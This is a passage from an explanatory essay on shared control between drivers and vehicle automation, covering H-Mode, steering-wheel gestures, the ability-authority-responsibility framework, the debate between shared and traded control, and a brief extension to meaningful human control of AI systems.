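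The automation continually checks which manoeuvres are possible and displays them, for example as paths on the road ahead in a head-up display. Suppose a driver is behind a lorry in the middle lane and the display shows that she can move to the left lane. She twists the wheel briefly to the left. During this gesture, the software compares her movement with the available manoeuvres and checks whether a lane change is safe and legal. If it is, the car changes lanes, and she can feel the manoeuvre through the wheel and influence it. She can cancel the request by stopping the gesture partway, or abort the lane change by twisting the wheel to the right.

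If another car is alongside, the automation recognises the gesture but keeps the car in its lane. Herzberger and colleagues describe no equivalent of Conduct-by-Wire's ten-second wait, so the driver would presumably have to repeat the gesture. Without a wait, an unexpected lane change is less likely, but the driver has to know whether the automation rejected the gesture or failed to recognise it, so that she can tell whether to look over her shoulder or twist harder.

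### A twist that is also steering

The way the car distinguished gestures from ordinary steering depended on the level of automation. At SAE Levels 3 and 4, turning the wheel did not steer the car directly, so a twist could only be a command. At Level 2, the wheel still steered the car, so software counted a movement as a gesture only if it was strong enough.

The software did not register a twist below this threshold as a gesture, but the wheels still turned slightly, and the car drifted into the next lane under manual control. The driver might well believe that the automation was changing lanes and checking for other traffic, when she was doing it herself. Lowering the threshold would turn some ordinary corrections into lane changes, the same dilemma as with H-Mode's firm grip.

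Swiping avoids the force threshold but conflicts with holding the wheel. At Level 2 the driver had to keep at least one hand on the wheel, and the software could mistake that hand for half of a two-handed gesture. Conduct-by-Wire avoided both kinds of confusion by putting commands on a separate touchpad and keeping the wheel for steering, but this leaves the driver's hand on an armrest when she needs to take over.

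Herzberger and colleagues tested the gestures with 26 people aged 19 to 64, in a simulator that did not move. The route included junctions, a motorway with roadworks, and a car park. Participants drove manually, and with each gesture set at both Level 2 and Levels 3/4. They first tried each version without an explanation, then had it explained and drove again. Each session lasted about four hours.

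Most gestures led to the right response, and the researchers counted refusing an unsafe manoeuvre as right. When the software erred, it generally failed to carry out a possible manoeuvre, which is safer than carrying out an unwanted one. But swiping forwards or backwards at Level 2 produced a relatively high rate of unintended responses.

Participants handled more than 75% of the driving situations correctly in every condition, regardless of how many attempts they needed. This is fair for a first encounter with a new way of driving, but it means that up to a quarter of situations could have gone wrong. A missed turning delays the driver by a few minutes, but on a short motorway slip road, a driver whose gestures fail has to steer instead. The study does not report how well participants did this.

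They preferred pushing and twisting to swiping at both levels, and at Levels 3/4 they preferred it even to manual driving. The Level 2 versions were less popular than either manual driving or the higher levels. By contrast, the 20 participants in the mediator study found loose rein the most comfortable setting. The difference may be because H-Mode's stick continuously supported what the driver was doing, whereas the Vorreiter wheel at Level 2 had two functions that the driver had to keep apart. The studies' samples and simulators differed too much to confirm this.

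### Commands compared with continuous touch

The simplest manoeuvre command is already available in some production cars, where a driver using a Level 2 system can start an automatic lane change with the indicator lever. The lever has advantages over a twist of the wheel because drivers know it, it points in the direction of the manoeuvre, nobody uses it to steer, and it warns other drivers. But it can express little more than left or right, and a driver who indicates before deciding to move may start a lane change too soon. Herzberger and colleagues mention a Honda concept car with controls closer to their own, and call for a standard set of gestures so that drivers do not have to learn a new set for each make.

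Commands of any kind are easier than continuous touch in that the driver acts once and the car does the rest. She needs neither strength nor a steady hand, and she does not have to interpret a changing force. A menu or display also shows her what is possible before she gives a command. With H-Mode, she may learn that a lane change is impossible only when she pushes the stick and feels resistance.

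What the driver loses depends on the design. With pieDrive, her finger rests on a pad that conveys nothing about the car, so between commands she can follow what the car is doing only through her eyes, ears and sense of motion. With steering gestures, she can still feel the wheel move if she keeps her hands on it, but she doesn't need to at the higher levels. A long motorway journey may require only a few commands an hour, and for the rest of it she is back in the monitoring role that Bainbridge described. A lack of commands doesn't reveal inattention either, because an alert driver who is content to stay in her lane also gives none. On loose rein, a missing push in a bend could reveal it.

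The two approaches also differ in their errors. A command can be missed, mistaken for another, or carried out after the driver has forgotten it, so the car may perform a whole manoeuvre she did not want or omit one she was counting on. With continuous touch, errors more often develop gradually, as when driver and automation settle on an unsafe gap. The driver has a better chance of noticing such an error early because she can feel it in her hand from the start, if the force is strong enough. This advantage shrinks in a sudden emergency, when a driver who grabs the wheel needs the car to respond at once, whether she had been commanding manoeuvres or sharing the steering.

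## Design principles drawn from the prototypes, and the objections to them

A driver has to understand what the car is doing, whether she gives it commands or shares the steering with it. The H-Mode researchers drew several general principles from this need. Flemisch and colleagues presented the earliest ones in their 2008 paper on the automation spectrum as concepts they had found useful in their daily work, and reported no experiments on them. Critics have since questioned whether keeping the driver involved is worth the effort.

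### Compatibility inside and out

The central principle is compatibility between person and machine, which has an outer and an inner part. Outer compatibility is the fit between the machine's hardware and the person's senses and limbs. For example, a lever has to suit the driver's hand, and the driver has to be able to feel the machine's signals. The accelerator pedal in DLR's 2010 prototype fell short because its push grew too slowly for most drivers to notice.

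Inner compatibility is the fit between how the automation handles a situation and how the person thinks about it. A program that calculates a new wheel angle many times a second may steer well, but if it has no representation of overtaking, it cannot signal to the driver that it is about to overtake, or interpret her wish to stay behind a lorry. Flemisch and colleagues therefore had the automation plan at the same levels as the driver, from the route down to the movement of the wheel, and exchange proposals with her at each level.

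Like a plug and a socket, the driver and the automation can be compatible without being alike. The automation can measure distances with a laser and score every possible manoeuvre at once, as long as the driver recognises the result. Flemisch and colleagues described overall compatibility as the product of inner and outer compatibility. They gave no way to measure either, but multiplying them implies that one cannot replace the other. A clear vibration, for example, is of little use if the driver cannot understand the plan behind it.

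This principle may reduce performance somewhat. The best path through dense traffic might not match any manoeuvre that a driver would name, so automation that has to plan in terms of such manoeuvres might miss it.

Flemisch and colleagues also thought it essential for the driver and the automation to stay in contact on all levels at once, so that the driver can concentrate on one level without losing track of the others. While she works out which exit to take, the automation does more of the steering. If she steers round a broken-down van herself, the automation keeps track of the route. Schutte and Flemisch had discussed this idea, "fluid automation", in 2002.

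Another principle is that the driver's understanding of the car takes priority over the car's ability to learn her habits. If the car adapts to her while she is still learning how it behaves, each is adjusting to a partner that has just changed. For example, the car may start braking earlier because she seems nervous, while she starts leaving the braking to the car. This is a reason for caution about the hope, expressed in the 2003 proposal, that vehicle and driver would grow used to each other like horse and rider.

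Designers should also keep the number of modes small to avoid mode confusion, as Flemisch and colleagues advised in 2024. H-Mode offers the driver only three modes, or "reins".

### Ability, authority, control and responsibility

In 2012, the H-Mode researchers published a framework for checking whether a division of work between person and machine makes sense. It has four terms:

| Term | Meaning | Example on loose rein |
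|---|---|---|
| Ability | Having the skill and resources, including time, to perceive a situation, choose a suitable action and carry it out | The driver sees a slow lorry and has time to respond |
| Authority | What the designers allow a person or machine to do | She may choose the manoeuvre, or change to tight rein |
| Control | Actually influencing the situation so that it develops as one wants | She pushes the stick and the car changes lanes |
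| Responsibility | A duty that someone has beforehand, and accountability afterwards | She has to watch the road, and a court may later ask whether she did |

Authority includes the right to change how control is divided. Designers can give this right to the driver, the automation or both. A machine cannot be accountable, so its share of responsibility falls to the people and companies behind it.

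The terms should constrain one another in this order:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Nobody should be held responsible for more than they are allowed to influence, or have authority over something they cannot handle. Whoever has more control should also carry more responsibility. When a parent and a small child cross a busy road, the parent decides when to go and bears all the responsibility, because the child cannot judge the traffic. A rider keeps most of the responsibility even when riding with a loose rein. The horse's breeder or owner is responsible only if the horse behaves outside the accepted range.

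A car can easily break these rules. In an invented example, a car driving itself at 120 km/h detects a stationary lorry late and hands control back 100 metres before reaching it. The car covers that distance in three seconds. If the driver needs three seconds to look up, understand the situation and press the brake, she hits the lorry before the car has slowed at all. She had the authority to brake at any moment and was fully responsible under the owner's manual, but the late handover left her without the ability to brake in time.

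The manufacturer could reply that she should have been watching all along and would then have seen the lorry earlier. But this assumes she can watch attentively for hours with nothing to do, which Bainbridge doubted. The designers could restore consistency by warning her sooner, though she would need about 170 metres to react and stop, even braking hard at 8 m/s². Or they could keep her hand on the controls so that she reacts faster, as H-Mode does. If neither is possible, the car should do the braking and its manufacturer should be responsible for the result.

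HAVEit's designers knowingly accepted one inconsistency because the law required it. If the driver was asleep or too slow to deal with an emergency, the car took control, but the driver kept the authority to override it. H-Mode's later mediator could disconnect the driver instead, which fits the framework better as long as the automation is right. If the automation has mistaken spray for a car, it has authority without the ability to use it correctly.

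The framework exposes such mismatches well, but it offers no way to measure ability, which can change from second to second. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2020), a review of more than 200 publications, still lists how to divide authority and responsibility according to ability as an open question.

### One scheme from steering to route planning

Flemisch later worked with researchers from other laboratories, including David Abbink of Delft University of Technology. In *Shared control is the sharp end of cooperation* (2016), they proposed that shared control is cooperation at the control level, and that humans and machines can also cooperate at higher levels.

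*Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles* (Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference between shared control and wider cooperation with two people carrying a table. Both move the table, manoeuvre it round obstacles and take it to a particular place in the room, so they cooperate on control, guidance and navigation. If a third person gives all the directions, the two carriers share only control. An ordinary lane-keeping system also shares only control, because it helps to steer the car but has no information about the destination.

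In *Joining the blunt and the pointy end of the spear* (2019), Flemisch, Abbink and colleagues compared shared control to the tip of a spear and cooperation on the higher levels to its shaft. Cooperation takes effect at the tip, but the tip needs the shaft behind it. They also added a fourth layer, for communication about the cooperation itself, which supports the other three. In H-Mode, pushing the stick left to request a lane change belongs to guidance, while squeezing it to change to tight rein belongs to the fourth layer.

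The scheme helps identify what a given system leaves out, but it is not evidence that cooperating on more levels makes driving safer. Each level is also another place where the driver and the automation can disagree.

### Dogs, drones and share trading

In *Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems*, Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues (2024) extended these ideas to AI-based systems in general. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where it covers both control over their use and accountability for the consequences. A drug dealer may have effective control of his attack dog without having meaningful control in this sense, whereas a well-trained police dog is both effective and under its officer's meaningful control. Flemisch and colleagues took from the horse the lesson that people can share control with another intelligent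 being, or trade it back and forth, on several levels.

Their example of share trading shows where the horse metaphor becomes less useful. In 2018, programs made about three-quarters of all trades on US stock markets, faster than any person could follow. On 6 May 2010, large numbers of these programs contributed to a sudden crash, which led to additional regulation. Nobody can guide thousands of programs from second to second as a rider guides a horse, so people have to exercise much of their control in advance, through rules and limits.

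The framework of ability and responsibility carries over more easily. Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, in *Research handbook on meaningful human control of artificial intelligence systems*, describe a drone pilot who may have only a split second to decide whether to strike a target and therefore relies heavily on the system's recommendation. The pilot has the authority to refuse the recommendation but little ability to check it. They add that it is hard in principle to understand how many systems based on deep neural networks produce their outputs, which amounts to poor inner compatibility.

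In their 2024 paper on levels of automation, Flemisch and colleagues used the word "co-system" for AI as well as vehicle automation, and distinguished three ways of working with one. A person and a machine with complementary competences can share a task. If their competences are similar, they can split the task into parts or debate the best solution. The paper reports no trials of these arrangements with AI, so they remain suggestions for designers.

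### Hands on the wheel, mind elsewhere

*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) contains the fullest argument about H-Mode's approach to driving. The three had debated the subject in front of students for ten years. Abbink defends haptic shared control and cites the horse as a model for it. De Winter prefers traded control, in which the driver and the automation take turns. Petermeijer weighs their arguments. Of the three, only Abbink had helped to write the cooperation scheme.

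Abbink argues that continuous forces on the wheel keep the driver engaged and let her feel the automation's limits. Petermeijer finds this plausible but sees little evidence for it. He suggests that after prolonged use a driver may be physically engaged but mentally distracted. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which continuous force feedback reduced distraction from a secondary task, which supports Abbink's argument, but a short simulator session cannot show how a driver will behave after a year of commuting.

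Systems already on the market need more than touch to keep drivers involved. De Winter points out that Volvo's Pilot Assist uses status lights and warnings to keep drivers' hands on the wheel, which adds to their workload. Drivers may also offset some of the safety benefit by going faster. In one simulator study he cites, they averaged 113 km/h with shared steering and 106 km/h without, enough to raise crash energy by about 15%. The experimenters prevented the speed increase by weakening the assistance above a certain speed.

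### Whether the driver is worth the trouble

De Winter also argues that negotiation makes work for the driver and gains very little. In a simulated drive on a narrow road, shared steering reduced the average distance from the middle of the lane from 8.7 to 7.4 centimetres, and automation can keep a lane very well by itself. Shared steering also means that the wheel sometimes pushes against the driver. Drivers of production cars trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, and one explanation was discomfort.

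De Winter's best evidence comes from emergencies. In a simulator experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, the automation steered round a pedestrian, except when the experimenters made it do nothing or steer into oncoming traffic. De Winter calculated what would happen in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 99% of them and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. Automation alone would cause 10 collisions. When it shared control, there would be 55 if it pushed hard and 228 if it pushed gently.

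The comparison favours automation partly because the experimenters had programmed it to avoid the pedestrian every time it worked. The calculation also leaves out cases in which the car swerves when there is no emergency. Still, the comparison is a good argument against asking a driver to negotiate when there is no time. H-Mode's designers had reached much the same conclusion, since their automation brakes or swerves by itself at the last stage. Abbink considers emergency systems a separate matter, because they do something the driver cannot do in time.

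Shared control has an advantage when errors are less urgent. In a test-track experiment by Petermeijer and others, the automation steered a car close past a parked one. Under traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over, whereas under shared control they could correct its path while it stayed on, though they felt the wheel resist. They preferred shared control, at least in this situation.

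De Winter considers a total failure just before a bend, like the one in the Braunschweig simulator, too rare to decide the matter. But in San Antonio, a known design limit kept the Ford from slowing for a stationary car, and a driver can encounter such a limit even when nothing has broken down.

The two sides agree more than the debate format suggests. Abbink accepts that traded control is best once automation is reliable enough for car companies to take responsibility while it is driving. Petermeijer concludes that traded control suits simple, structured roads, where the car can give plenty of warning or bring itself to safety. His example is the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz announced in 2021, which worked on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and gave drivers ten seconds to take over. He would use shared control in more complex surroundings where the system's limits are unclear,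 and manual driving in the most complex traffic. He calls this division hypothetical. If it is right, H-Mode is most useful in conditions of intermediate complexity, and that range will shrink as automation improves.

### When the driver misjudges who is in charge

Shared control should make it obvious that the automation is on, because the driver can feel its force. But De Winter notes that a driver who holds the wheel lightly or happens to follow the automation's intended path may feel nothing. The force is then too weak for her to tell whether the automation is steering the same way she is or has switched off.

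The 2012 framework describes two ways this can go wrong. If driver and automation both act as if they are in control, there is a control surplus, and they struggle over the wheel. If each acts as if the other is in control, there is a control deficit, and nobody steers. A surplus is unpleasant, but the driver notices it and can take over, whereas a deficit can put the car off the road before she notices anything. HAVEit's "handshake" between driver and car was meant to prevent a deficit, and the coloured path on H-Mode's display can help the driver notice one.

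Drivers also change cars. Weiser, Preutenborbeck and colleagues (2025), in *From Human Computer Interaction to Human Systems Migration*, describe a driver who moves from a car with radar-based cruise control to one that relies on cameras. Both cars are at Level 2, but in heavy rain the second may miss a vehicle that the first would have detected, and the driver may not be ready to brake. Someone who moves to a car with less automation may wait for it to brake when it has no such function. Weiser and colleagues see the greatest danger between Level 2 and Levels 3 and 4, where people can easily mistake the less capable system for the more capable one, and they call this the "unsafe valley" of automation.

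H-Mode does not remove this problem, because its signals help only if the driver knows what they mean in the car she is driving. The standard touch language proposed in 2003 would reduce the confusion, but manufacturers would have to agree on one. Weiser and colleagues plan to study such changes in a simulator, using H-Mode's interaction mediator, but have not yet reported results.

### Who answers for a shared decision

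One common way to combine the two partners' commands, as Wang and colleagues describe it, is a weighted average:

*u* = *λu*<sub>human</sub> + (1 − *λ*)*u*<sub>automation</sub>

Here *u* is the command that reaches the car, and *λ* is the driver's share, between 0 and 1. Suppose her share is 0.3. She steers 10 degrees left to avoid a cyclist, but the automation has not detected the cyclist and steers straight ahead. The wheels turn 3 degrees, and the car hits the cyclist. She had 30% of the control, but it would be absurd to give her 30% of the blame, since only she steered to avoid the collision. A recording could show both commands, but someone would still have to judge which command was right.

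Shared control could lead to two opposite problems with responsibility, because the driver always contributes to what happens but may not be able to change it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) addresses the first, a gap where nobody can properly be held morally responsible for what a system did. The second is that a person takes the blame for a machine's failure, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. The headline of TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don’t become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023) refers to this danger.

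Abbink argues that drivers should share control with their automation as long as they are held responsible when it fails. Sharing control should give them a better chance of preventing the accidents they will have to answer for. This argument is consistent with the 2012 framework and is a good defence of tight and loose rein. It does not cover the moments when the car disconnects the driver, for which the manufacturer would have to answer.

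It also does not cover secured rein, which the H-Mode researchers themselves describe unclearly. In their 2017 overview, Flemisch and colleagues write that the driver has to observe the traffic while the automation has full control, but their diagram places her out of the loop. If she is typing on a laptop when the car hits something, she is negligent according to the text but, going by the diagram, may have been using the car as intended.
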